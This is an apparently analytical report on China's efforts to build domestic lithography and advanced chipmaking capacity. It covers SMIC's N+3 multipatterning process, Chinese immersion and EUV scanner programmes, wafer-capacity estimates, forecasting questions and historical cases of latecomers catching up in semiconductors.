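In March 2025 the hardware news site TechPowerUp published a story about a Huawei EUV machine with "ASML Monopoly in Trouble" in its headline. The site reported that trial production was due in late 2025 and mass manufacturing in 2026. That December, the people who described the Shenzhen prototype to Reuters said it produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

Similar confusion arose in July 2026, when news spread that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun "mass production" of immersion DUV scanners. *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (James, 2026) gives the planned output as roughly five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

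Even five machines could supply a substantial AI chip fab if they worked well. If each performed as well as the hypothetical scanner in the previous section, with about 1.05 million exposures a year, and each wafer needed 60 immersion exposures, together they could process about 87,500 wafers a year. The main reason for doubt is that nobody has shown they can work that well. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) quotes JP Morgan analysts who say that what matters is yield, alignment, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs. The newspaper's source expected the machines to need further testing. Some coverage also confused the technologies. The web summary of Griessel's *China Has Made Its Biggest Breakthrough Yet In Homegrown Chip Manufacturing* (2026) says that only "Aishengna", which must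 mean ASML, can make EUV machines, but the article itself is about DUV.

High domestic content at the prototype stage can also be mistaken for independent production. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex unveiled an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts and, it said, 90% Chinese content. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that it is three to five years from mass production. A light source is only one component of a scanner, so this is not yet a working scanner prototype. Even with 90% Chinese content, a foreign government may be able to stop production by withholding one part from the other 10%.

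Such announcements can be accurate but have little significance for commercial production. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, makes this point in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), saying that a South Korean equipment maker could truthfully describe its own EUV source in similar terms. Ahn suspects that China wants to convince the United States that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points to domestic pressure on state-funded projects to show results.

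### Forecasting questions

Small differences in wording change what a forecast predicts. *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023) is a question on the forecasting website Metaculus. In August 2025 the median answer was November 2027, with half of the probability between September 2025 and October 2030. AI Futures Project points out that the question depends on the phrase "fully functional EUV lithography machine". A single prototype might satisfy that many years before any fab could use such machines in volume. The word "domestically" is also ambiguous, since it could mean assembled in China or made entirely from Chinese parts.

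In June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV* gave an 87% chance of this happening before 2033. The title does not specify who must make the EUV scanner, so if ASML were allowed to sell its scanners to China, a Chinese fab could qualify by using them and be no more independent than before. Forecasters on the same site gave a 90% chance that a Chinese EUV machine would be on the market by 2033, but a machine could be on the market without working well enough to satisfy a customer.

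RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) is much stricter. It requires a machine that can process at least 90 wafers an hour, about half the speed of ASML's latest model, and excludes research and demonstration machines. However, it sets no minimum yield and allows foreign parts. Forecasters gave this a 45% chance of happening before 2030. A parallel question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024), required 140 wafers an hour before 2026, and forecasters gave it a 37% chance. In July 2026, Aishengna's immersion machines were still awaiting further tests.

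The strictest wording is in a small play-money market, Manifold's *Will China deploy domestic EUV sub-7nm chips for major tech*. It requires a chip from a process finer than 7 nm, made with Chinese EUV technology that has no critical foreign components, and in commercial use at a major Chinese company by the end of 2026. Traders gave this a 7% chance. It is the only one of these questions that clearly requires independence, at least in lithography, but its early deadline would make the probability low under almost any wording. At the other extreme, CSET asked seven experts in a 2021 survey when China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry, which is closer to parity than to a first working machine.

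All of these questions concern what China will be able to make. None of them covers whether China would let inspectors count it.

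## How long earlier latecomers took to catch up in chipmaking

Any forecast of Chinese chip production needs an estimate of how long it takes to get from a first attempt to volume production. One way to get a starting estimate is reference-class forecasting, which looks at how long similar past projects took before considering what is unusual about the new one. This guards against taking a project's own schedule at face value. The method works best with hundreds of cases, as with railways and bridges, but only a dozen or so serious attempts to catch up in chipmaking have left good records. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which attempts the forecaster includes.

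*Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) quotes confidential advice that a South Korean research institute gave the government in the early 1980s. The institute argued that a chip industry needed a population of over 100 million, income above $10,000 a head and a home market that would buy more than half the output. Japan was the only country in East Asia that met these conditions, so the institute was effectively forecasting from a single case. Samsung went ahead anyway, and by 1992 it sold more of the main type of memory chip than any Japanese company.

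### Memory in Japan and South Korea

That main type is DRAM, the working memory of a computer. In the early 1970s, Japanese companies had almost caught up on the 1K chip, which stores about a thousand bits, when American companies brought out the 4K. The same thing happened with the 16K. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan also describes Japanese makers as well behind in both later generations.

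In 1976 the Japanese government and the main computer makers started a joint research programme, the VLSI project. METI, the industry ministry, puts the cost at about 73 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion. CSIS's *Japan's Semiconductor Industrial Policy from the 1970s to Today* gives the government's contribution as $300 million, but at the exchange rates of the time that is closer to the whole budget. According to Shin, the companies stopped trying to catch up on the current generation of chips and worked on two generations at once. They had a 64K chip in 1979, at nearly the same time as the Americans. They were also better at manufacturing. When Hewlett-Packard tested 16K chips in 1980, those from the best American supplier had six times as many errors as those from the worst Japanese one.

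METI credits the project with raising Japan's share of the world chip market from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988, but the ministry is judging its own predecessor's policy, and researchers still argue about how much the project mattered. Shin notes that only 15–20% of the budget went to joint laboratories. Japanese companies also invested more than American ones between 1973 and 1978, at 17.8% of sales compared with 12%.

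Samsung copied the strategy but bought its starting technology. It got designs for 64K and 256K chips from Micron and a production process from Sharp (Okuyama 2014, *半導体の歴史*). 주 (2019) lists agreements with six foreign companies between 1983 and 1985, and puts investment in Samsung's two chip plants at about 250 billion won (roughly $300 million) by the end of 1984. Moon, in *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years*, reports that the 64K chip of 1983 cut Samsung's gap with the leaders from ten years to four. According to ETRI, the government laboratory involved, the gap was down to one year by February 1989, when a joint Korean project produced a 4M chip.

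Samsung was the first company to mass-produce the next generation, in 1991, and it led the world in DRAM sales a year later. However, in Asia Economy's *Interview with Im Hyung-kyu, Former Samsung Electronics President*, Im says that Samsung's technology was no better than Japan's at that point and pulled ahead only by the late 1990s. Samsung therefore took nine years to lead in sales and about fifteen to lead in technology. It was also lucky that a 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan set a floor on DRAM prices just when it needed the income, because its memory business lost money for the first seven years.

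### Foundries in Taiwan and China

TSMC raised $282 million in its first three rounds of funding, according to Dick James's *A Trip Down TSMC Memory Lane*. Taiwan's government and the Dutch company Philips were the largest investors in the first round. The South China Morning Post's *Taiwan became top chip manufacturer with US help. Can it stay there?* reports that TSMC got its first processes from ITRI, a government institute that had licensed technology from the American company RCA and sent engineers to the United States for training.

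TSMC started in 1987 about two process generations behind the leaders, according to Cadence, the design-software company. It caught up in ten years, according to the industry website SemiWiki. *TSMC Sets Sights on #1* (Diefendorff, 2000), a more careful account, reports that TSMC was still two years behind the industry's published roadmap in 1997. It first reached volume production on schedule in 1999, with its 180 nm process. Even then, its fastest transistors were 6–10% slower than those of IBM and Intel.

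Dick James thinks TSMC was briefly ahead of Intel at 130 nm, around 2003, and lost the lead in 2004. TSMC regained the lead around 2018, when Intel was years late with its 10 nm process, according to a Bloomberg article republished by TechCentral. Depending on how catching up is defined, TSMC took 12, 16 or 31 years.

SMIC, which started in 2000, has never caught up. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, reports that SMIC reached volume production at 14 nm four years after TSMC did with its equivalent process. SMIC was making 7 nm chips by 2021, three years after TSMC. TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* found similarities with TSMC's process, but its title misleadingly suggests that SMIC had no western equipment. According to SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*, almost all the machines on SMIC's 14 nm line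 could also make 7 nm chips, and the US government had freely granted licences to export them.

CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, was founded in 2016, soon after Micron rejected a $23 billion Chinese takeover bid. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's decade-long semiconductor push* describes the bid as an attempt at a short cut. CXMT drew on designs from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, and in 2019 began selling a type of DRAM that the leaders had introduced about five years earlier. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) judged that Chinese memory makers made significant progress until about 2020 but had since lost ground.

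### Failures in China and the Soviet bloc

China had tried several times before. *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (2019) cites an assessment that in 1965 China's chip industry was far ahead of Taiwan's and South Korea's and "at least as sophisticated as Japan". The Cultural Revolution then wiped out much of that progress. By 1985 state factories had imported 24 second-hand production lines for about $480 million, well above what TSMC raised in its first rounds, but only one factory met its targets. An American visitor to a Shanghai plant at about that time found chips 10–15 years out of date and yields as low as 20–40%.

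Two Chinese projects in the 1990s relied on foreign partners. Project 908 took eight years to get from idea to production, by which time its technology was obsolete. Project 909 began production on time because the Japanese company NEC copied the layout of one of its own plants and staffed the new plant mainly with Japanese engineers. As a result, Chinese engineers learned little.

The Soviet Union and East Germany faced a Western embargo on advanced equipment, which they partly evaded through smuggling and espionage. From the 1960s the Soviet industry increasingly copied American chips. Its version of Intel's 8080 processor, designed in 1974, came out in the late 1970s, and its version of the 8086, from 1978, came out in the mid-1980s. East Germany launched a large microelectronics programme in 1977. In 1988 it showed samples of a 1-megabit DRAM, only about two years after Toshiba began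 mass-producing one, but it never made the chip in volume.

### Toolmakers

ASML was a latecomer. Nikon and Canon were already strong when it began in 1984 with technology from Philips. According to AI Futures Project, Nikon delivered the first DUV machine for research in 1988 and ASML sold its first in 1991. ASML overtook Nikon in total sales around 2002.

Nikon and Canon then failed at EUV, despite decades of experience in lithography. AI Futures Project attributes this to the difficulty of processing wafers reliably and at scale. ASML could afford to spend years developing EUV before selling it commercially because TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in the company. The US government also hindered Nikon by keeping it out of the American EUV research consortium that ASML joined in 1999.

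SMEE, the Chinese scanner maker, could produce machines for 90 nm chips after 23 years, but few chipmakers use them. An executive told Nikkei Asia about seeing one that still did not work properly after a year at a customer's plant.

### The cases side by side

The spending figures in the table cover different things, so they give only a sense of scale. "Open" means the latecomer could buy most of the foreign equipment it wanted.

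| Latecomer | Start | Gap at the start | Result | Known spending | Foreign tools and know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, DRAM | 1976 | About one generation | Level in 1979 (3 years) | 73 billion yen on the joint project | Open |
| Samsung, DRAM | 1983 | 4 years, after buying designs | Led sales in 1992 (9 years) | About $300 million by 1984 | Open, with licences |
| TSMC | 1987 | About two generations | On the industry roadmap in 1999 (12 years) | $282 million by 1988 | Open, with licences |
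| SMIC | 2000 | About two generations | About 5 years behind in 2024 | No comparable figure | Open at first, restricted later |
| CXMT | 2016 | About 5 years at first product | Still behind in 2024 | No comparable figure | Open at first, restricted later |
| Chinese state factories | Around 1980 | 10 years or more | Failed | $480 million on 24 lines | Second-hand lines |
| Soviet Union | 1960s | A few years | Never level | Unknown | Embargo, copying and smuggling |
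| East Germany | 1977 | Several years | Samples in 1988, no volume | Billions of marks | Embargo, copying and smuggling |
| ASML, all scanners | 1984 | About 3 years in DUV | Led sales around 2002 (18 years) | No comparable figure | Open |
| Nikon and Canon, EUV | 1990s | Roughly level | Gave up | No comparable figure | Mostly open, but outside the US consortium |
| SMEE | 2002 | More than 10 years | 90 nm machines, few in use | No comparable figure | Some foreign parts |

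The start dates are debatable. Japan's three years are counted from the VLSI project, but its companies and government had been trying to catch up since around 1960. Counting from then would give nearly twenty years. Samsung had been in the chip business for nine years before its 64K chip.

### Fixed and moving targets

"Catching up" can mean reaching the level the leader had when the latecomer started, or reaching the level the leader has now. Suppose a latecomer starts g years behind, and in each calendar year covers ground that took the leader r years. Then:

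- time to reach the leader's old level = g / r
- time to draw level with a leader who keeps moving = g / (r − 1), if r is greater than 1

Samsung went from four years behind the leaders in 1983 to one year behind in 1989. It covered nine years of the leaders' progress in six years, so r was about 1.5. At that rate, it would have matched the leaders' 1983 technology in under three years and caught up with them after eight, in 1991, the year it became the first to mass-produce the 16M chip.

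The time a latecomer needs to reach the frontier depends heavily on r, its speed relative to the leader's. A latecomer that starts ten years behind and moves at 1.5 times the leader's speed needs about seven years to reach the standard the leader had at the start, and twenty to reach the frontier. At 1.25 times the leader's speed, those times are eight and forty years. At the same speed as the leader, it reaches every standard ten years late and never catches up.

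SMIC has been close to that last case. ITIF quotes Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights as saying that Chinese companies were two generations behind in 2024, as they had been five and ten years earlier. More recently, SMIC has probably fallen further behind. AI Futures Project still gives 7 nm as China's most advanced node, and TSMC reached 7 nm in 2018, so by this measure the gap has grown from three years in 2021 to eight in 2026. SMIC has improved its 7 nm process in the meantime, but TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* scorns headlines that call the third version of the process shockingly close to Western technology.

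A government that wants to stay ahead in AI cares whether latecomers catch up with the leading chipmakers, who keep improving, but chip accounting mostly depends on when latecomers reach fixed levels of performance. A factory that could make chips like the H100 in 2035 would be far behind TSMC, but each chip would do as much arithmetic as an H100 does today. The dates that matter most to an inspector are therefore earlier than the dates for Chinese "parity".

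### Why leaders stay ahead

Shin counts only two changes of leadership in the chip industry in more than five decades, both in memory. TSMC overtook Intel in processors after Shin wrote. The cases suggest four reasons why such changes are rare.

Chip engineers learn by changing something after each problem and seeing whether yield improves, so the company with the most production runs has the most chances to learn. Bloomberg's reporters thought TSMC passed Intel largely because it made processors for smartphones, which by 2018 outsold PCs almost six to one. Some problems appear only in large-scale production. Dick James tells how TSMC adopted a new insulating material at 180 nm that passed every test in development but proved unreliable in volume. Its engineers worked through Christmas and Chinese New Year to put the old material back.

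A simple learning curve can illustrate the leader's cost advantage. If costs fall by 20% every time a company's total output doubles, a company that has made ten times as many wafers as its rival has doubled its output 3.3 more times, so its costs would be about 48% of the rival's (0.8 to the power of 3.3). This example is hypothetical, and a latecomer can copy some of the leader's improvements without repeating its mistakes.

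Fixed costs have also risen. A leading plant cost about $7 billion in 2018, and ITIF puts the newest at over $30 billion. AI Futures Project gives TSMC's revenue as $122 billion in 2025 and SMIC's as $8 billion in 2024. A $30 billion plant would equal about three months of TSMC's revenue and almost four years of SMIC's. The leader may also pay less for the same machines. Samsung moved early to 12-inch wafers, which gave 2.3 times the output of 8-inch ones for 1.7 times the investment. As the first bulk buyer of the equipment, Samsung got discounts that cut its own investment to 1.3 times that for 8-inch wafers.

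Leading firms develop chipmaking machines together with their suppliers and customers. The TSMC director responsible for EUV described ASML and TSMC as "one team". Zeiss told Nikkei Asia that the optics for ASML's high-NA machine took 25 years of collaboration and over 10 million working hours. A latecomer can buy the finished machine if the seller is allowed to supply it, but gets it later and has had no say in its design.

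Much of the knowledge is in people's heads, so a latecomer can get some of it by hiring experienced engineers. In 2001 a senior Samsung engineer moved to its struggling rival Hynix and set up Samsung's system of mass production there, which Shin considers crucial to Hynix's recovery. AI Futures Project gives similar credit to Liang Mong Song, who joined SMIC after working at TSMC and Samsung and brought other engineers with him. Hiring is a harder way to learn to build a scanner, because the knowledge is spread over so many specialists. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei Asia that the people who worked on the light source mostly have no idea how the optics work.

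Leaders have still lost ground when they misjudged a change in technology. Toshiba and NEC built the memory cells of their 4-megabit chips down into the silicon, while Samsung stacked its cells on top. The two Japanese companies had to switch to stacking halfway through development and lost their lead.

### Does the class fit China?

Seven of the eleven latecomers had not caught up when they gave up or when someone last measured the gap. The four successes in the table took between 3 and 18 years, with a median of about 10. A forecast based only on those four might give China a decade from a serious start, which would be a mistake because it ignores the seven with no finishing date. One of them, SMIC, shows that catching up can take more than 24 years.

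Even this table probably has too few failures. Historians write about Samsung and TSMC because they succeeded, and Shin acknowledges that one of the main theories of catching up came from studying successful latecomers. In 2000 Diefendorff described a tight race between TSMC and another Taiwanese foundry, UMC, and said that Chartered, in Singapore, had similarly aggressive plans. UMC later stopped at 14 nm, and Chartered became part of GlobalFoundries, which stopped at 12 nm. Two of the three contenders therefore dropped out, even though UMC and GlobalFoundries had full access to foreign equipment.

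However, four of the seven unsuccessful cases are Chinese, and they are hardly independent of one another. The state factories of the 1980s had problems that SMIC does not, such as research being done in laboratories far from the factories. The Soviet bloc's failures may have been due more to central planning than to embargoes.

Access to equipment is a more serious difficulty. All four successful latecomers could buy most of what they needed abroad. South Korea still imported 97% of its chipmaking equipment in 1989, three years before Samsung took the lead. Japanese companies relied less on imports but still bought about half of their equipment abroad in 1980. TSMC's head of research thought the company's switch to copper wiring went smoothly because toolmakers had made it simple. The earlier latecomers learned to use the world's best machines, while China also has to learn to build them.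 IGCC, a University of California research institute, notes that no country or company has ever built a self-sufficient chip supply chain.

China also has advantages that the earlier latecomers lacked. It knows which technical approaches worked, and it has a far larger home market than South Korea, Taiwan or the Soviet Union had. Its government also subsidizes chipmakers more heavily. METI calculates that subsidies equaled 1.3% to 4.1% of Chinese chip companies' sales from 2009 to 2017, compared with at most 0.5% for the Japanese companies around the time of the VLSI project. The third phase of China's national chip fund alone has $48 billion. That may still be too little. Jimmy Goodrich of RAND has estimated that true self-sufficiency would take at least another $1 trillion.

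No earlier latecomer combined a market and budget as large as China's with exclusion from the best tools. Japan had the market and some state money but could buy equipment freely, while the Soviet Union was shut out but had little commercial demand for chips. The successful cases are therefore a reasonable guide to how long a Chinese fab would need to master a process once it had good machines. The total time would probably be longer if China also had to develop the machines. Some of the work can overlap, since fabs help toolmakers test prototypes, but a fab cannot learn much about volume production until its scanners run reliably.

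## What China can make without EUV

SMIC was able to learn to make 7 nm chips in volume because it had already bought reliable scanners from ASML, all of them DUV machines. ASML was due to ship SMIC an EUV scanner in 2019, but US pressure stopped the sale, according to Nikkei Asia. SMIC therefore prints its finest layers with immersion DUV and multipatterning.

The company has developed three 7 nm-class processes, called N+1, N+2 and N+3. N+2 reached the market in 2023 in Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor. N+3, the newest, is used in the Kirin 9030, which Huawei began selling in late 2025.

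### How SMIC prints N+3

Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut open a Kirin 9030 and measured its layers under an electron microscope. The finest wires repeat every 32.5 nm. One round of the sidewall method can only get the spacing down to 40 nm, so these wires need two rounds. SMIC can start from lines that repeat every 130 nm, which are easy to print, and halve the spacing twice. It makes the transistors' fins, which repeat about every 32 nm, the same way. The finished wires alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width, which is consistent with two rounds, since small errors in each round make some gaps wider than others.

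The sidewall method produces only long parallel lines, so the fab needs further exposures to cut them into separate wires. Each cut must sever one line without touching its neighbours 32.5 nm away.

SMIC also saves space through the chip's layout, for example by putting the contact that switches a transistor directly above the transistor instead of beside it. TSMC's N6 process has a similar density but does not use this trick. Its finest wires repeat only about every 40 nm, so one round is enough.

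### 7 nm or 5 nm?

Sources disagree on what to call SMIC's N+3 process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) classifies it as a 7 nm-class process that falls well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. According to All About Industries, Nikkei has described SMIC's newer technology as "5-nanometer-like". Epoch AI uses the label "5–7 nm-class". Transistor density is more informative than any of these names.

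| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Uses EUV? |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | About 93 | No |
| TSMC N6 | 108 | Yes |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | No |
| TSMC N5 | About 138 | Yes |
| SMIC N+4 (not yet in production) | About 138 | No |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | Yes |

The figure for N+2 is a rough calculation from Ahmad and Wagner's measurements, which show that the layout's basic building block shrank by 18% between N+2 and N+3. The figure for N+4 is their estimate of what SMIC could achieve.

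N+3's transistor density is slightly higher than that of TSMC's N6 and 18% lower than N5's, so "6 nm" would be a fair name. The H100 is made on a version of TSMC's 5 nm node, so a die of the same size made on N+3 would have room for about 18% fewer transistors.

However, density makes N+3 look better than it is. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer arithmetic on 1 watt than Huawei's fastest phone core does on 4.5 watts. Some of that difference comes from Huawei's designs, and Apple uses newer nodes than N6, so the comparison does not measure SMIC's process alone. Comparisons of a single dimension, such as metal pitch, are even less reliable than comparisons of density. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (2026) correctly reports that SMIC's wires are closer together, but it also explains that Intel's process is denser overall and much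 more efficient.

SMIC still has room to improve without EUV. Epoch AI expects Huawei to move to N+4 with an AI chip due in late 2028. Ahmad and Wagner think each change needed for N+4 is plausible, but that together the changes are a harder step than going from N+2 to N+3. At least one more layer of wiring, and probably two, would need two rounds of halving. After that, SMIC could move the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which might bring the density to about 164 million transistors per square millimetre. Ahmad and Wagner expect reaching this density to cost far more without EUV than with it.

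### What the extra passes cost

A 7 nm chip needs up to 34 patterning steps with immersion DUV, compared with nine with EUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. If each step takes a day, including etching, cleaning and waiting for a free machine, the 25 additional steps would add more than three weeks to a process that normally takes about three months. The delay ties up money in unfinished wafers. It also slows learning, because engineers have to wait longer to see whether a change early in the process improves yield.

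SMIC has not published what an N+3 wafer costs. The main additional expenses are masks, scanner time, deposition, etching, and measuring whether the layers line up. Scanner time should rise proportionally less than the number of steps, because immersion machines expose wafers faster than EUV machines do.

SMIC does not publish its yields either. Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights, quoted by Tom's Hardware, expects significant yield problems on N+3, mainly because of the tightly spaced wires. The only recent number is a 2025 rumour that SMIC's "5 nm" yield was 60–70%. Sohail, in *SMIC’s Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range*, attributes it to a tipster and notes that others dispute it. Even if the rumour were true, it would not mean that SMIC could make AI chips at that yield, because their dies are larger. The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 mm². If 60–70% of such dies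 work, the simple yield formula gives only 23–36% for the 400 mm² logic dies in Huawei's Ascend 950. Spare circuits would raise that somewhat.

### How many wafers SMIC can make

Estimates of China's advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It called these figures conservative. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites Nikkei's sources as saying that the whole country made fewer than 20,000 a month in early 2026. The bank UBS estimates China's capacity at 28 nm and below at 30,000–50,000 wafers a month, and Tom's Hardware infers that capacity at 7 nm must be considerably lower.

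The estimates may differ partly because they count different things. SMIC can make 7 nm chips on most of the machines in its 14 nm line, so the capacity it could switch to 7 nm is larger than its 7 nm output. The lower figure is probably closer to what SMIC was producing in early 2026.

Either way, advanced chips are a small part of SMIC's capacity. AnySilicon gives the company's total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 as 1.097 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month, or about 490,000 wafers at the 12-inch size used for advanced chips. The 7 nm lines would be 4% of that total at 20,000 wafers a month and 9% at 45,000.

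Demand for 7 nm capacity in China is well above supply. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes this shortage as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity across all its nodes in the second quarter of 2026.

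Nikkei's sources say China wants to reach 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years, and some mention another 500,000 by 2030. The second target is larger than SMIC's entire current capacity, including older nodes, so it is better read as an ambition than a forecast.

SMIC is no longer the only Chinese company with a 7 nm process. Hua Hong, the country's second-largest foundry, can reportedly make 7 nm-class chips and was expected to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong because the government told it to. Companies linked to Huawei are also building pilot lines. An inspector counting China's advanced wafers would therefore need access to several companies' fabs.

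### The imported scanners

All of China's advanced production so far has depended on ASML scanners. The head of ASML's Chinese business told TMTPost (2023) that nearly 1,400 of the company's machines would be installed in the country by the end of 2023. That total includes measuring instruments and scanners for much older chips. Liang and Hsiao, in *Approximately 1,400 ASML equipment installed in China*, think most of the machines may not be used for advanced processes. ASML's target for annual production capacity worldwide was 600 DUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)* (2023). Because of a mistranslation, some articles claimed that ASML would install 600 in China by 2025.

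The number of immersion scanners China has is a more useful figure. ASML shipped 129 worldwide in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware, and Chinese customers bought an estimated 70% of them, or about 90, to stockpile before Dutch export restrictions tightened. Those restrictions now cover the NXT:1970i and newer models, which are the most suitable for multipatterning.

Ninety scanners is many more than 7 nm production needs. If each scanner makes 1.05 million exposures a year and each wafer needs 60, as in the earlier examples, 20,000 wafers a month would take about 14 scanners and 45,000 would take about 31. Many of the machines bought in 2024 went to memory makers or to fabs for older chips, and some may not align layers accurately enough for 7 nm. Still, the number of scanners in the country probably doesn't limit SMIC's advanced output.

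Keeping the scanners running is a bigger worry for China. ASML has engineers and spare parts in the country, and a ban on servicing would take both away. Chinese fabs have prepared for a ban by hiring third-party engineers and repairing older scanners with grey-market parts, according to James. This might keep many machines running for years. As parts wear out, alignment errors would probably affect the finest layers first, since those layers tolerate the least error.

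### The domestic scanners

Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2022 with links to Huawei, developed China's own immersion scanner. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing the scanner, code-named Mount Everest, and hoped to use it in production from 2027. The newspaper compared the design to ASML's NXT:1950i, which came out in 2008.

The work has since moved to Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company established in August 2023. *China's DUV shock* (Li, 2026) lists its registered capital as 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). Reuters' source said Aishengna had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and from SMEE, the older state-backed scanner maker (via The Straits Times). Company records show Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address. Aishengna has no website and has announced nothing about its machines.

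The first customers are SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, according to The Information. The five machines planned for 2026 equal about 4% of the 131 immersion scanners that ASML sold in 2025, and the 20 planned for 2027 equal about 15%. If the Chinese machines worked as well as the scanners in the calculation above, all 25 together could process about 36,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, which would equal most or all of SMIC's current advanced production.

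Their actual performance is unknown. The scanner reportedly prints 28 nm-class chips in a single exposure and could reach 7 nm with multipatterning. Despite the name, the finest wires on a 28 nm chip repeat about every 90 nm, which is close to the limit for any immersion scanner, so the Chinese machine may print lines nearly as fine as ASML's do. Speed, alignment and reliability are harder to match. ASML's best immersion scanner exposes 330 wafers an hour and aligns layers to within 2.5 nm, according to James, and Aishengna has released no comparable figures. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* advertises that an older model is available more than 97% of the time.

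The first machines are for testing on customers' production lines. The Information's sources expected delivery in 2026, and DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported at the end of July that Aishengna had already delivered five. Finished wafers with published speeds and yields would show that the tests had succeeded. Neither Aishengna nor its customers had released these figures when James reviewed the programme in August.

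Many of the machines' critical components come from Japan, and James attributes the low output planned for 2026 to delays in getting parts. Japan could therefore still slow the programme by restricting exports.

In November 2026 SMEE showed a new range of scanners. It said that its models for wafer fabrication were moving into volume production and that more than 90% of their key components were Chinese (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026). Scanners for wafer fabrication include much simpler machines than immersion models, however. SMEE's most advanced established product is a dry scanner for 90 nm chips. It announced a 28 nm immersion scanner in 2023, but no fab had put it into use by August 2026. In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract for a scanner that aligns layers to within 15 nm. That is adequate for older chips, but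 on N+3 it is almost half the distance from one wire to the next.

### Other tools

Chinese toolmakers do much better outside lithography. The country's semiconductor industry association calculates that domestic tools made up 35% of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. The share was above 40% in etching and deposition and 25% in measuring instruments, but only 18% in lithography, where most of the domestic machines were for older chips and packaging. The government now requires fabs to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies.

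Strength in etching and deposition tools is particularly useful to SMIC, because a fab that relies on multipatterning needs more of them than a fab with EUV does.

NAURA, the largest Chinese toolmaker, ranks sixth in the world according to Nikkei Asia. James puts it fifth in 2025, ahead of the American company KLA, but TechInsights had KLA in the top five that year. In March 2026, however, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of NAURA and two other companies jointly called China's toolmakers "small, fragmented, and weak".

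Nikkei Asia's sources said that SMIC and CXMT had both lost significant yield by using domestic equipment. Chipmakers keep trying it because they may lose access to foreign tools, so their purchases do not show how well it works. Their continued use helps the toolmakers improve. An engineer at NAURA told the newspaper that chipmakers share the settings and data from their foreign machines so that Chinese suppliers can tune their own.

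Design software is also less of an obstacle than it was. Huawei cannot buy from Synopsys or Cadence, yet it has shipped several processors on N+2 and N+3 using Chinese tools.

### Photoresist

Photoresist may be the hardest material to replace, because Chinese companies have only a tiny share of the immersion market, as James reported. Japanese companies such as JSR dominate the rest. The resist has to react to light the same way across the whole wafer and from batch to batch. If its sensitivity drifts, the lines come out too wide or too narrow, and the sidewall method carries that error through to the finished wires. A fab that changes supplier therefore has to test the new resist and readjust its process, even if the chemical is nominally the same.

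Stockpiling helps less with photoresist than with scanners, because photoresist generally keeps for only months, while a scanner can run for decades with maintenance. If Japan stopped selling photoresist, SMIC's advanced lines could run short within about a year, whether their scanners came from ASML or Aishengna.

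## China's attempt to build an EUV scanner

SMIC can probably make chips denser than N+3 with immersion DUV, but at rising cost. It cannot buy an EUV scanner, which would make them more cheaply, so Chinese engineers are trying to build one. They have a prototype that produces EUV light, and several groups are developing light sources. How much work remains depends on what a production scanner contains.

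### The light source

ASML's scanners make EUV light by firing laser pulses at droplets of molten tin. A generator shoots 50,000 droplets a second into a vacuum chamber at 70 metres a second, according to ASML. One laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc, and a second, much stronger pulse turns the disc into a plasma that glows at 13.5 nm. The reference site *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z* lists the droplets as about 20 micrometres across and the laser's average power as about 20 kilowatts, of which only about 5% comes out as usable EUV light.

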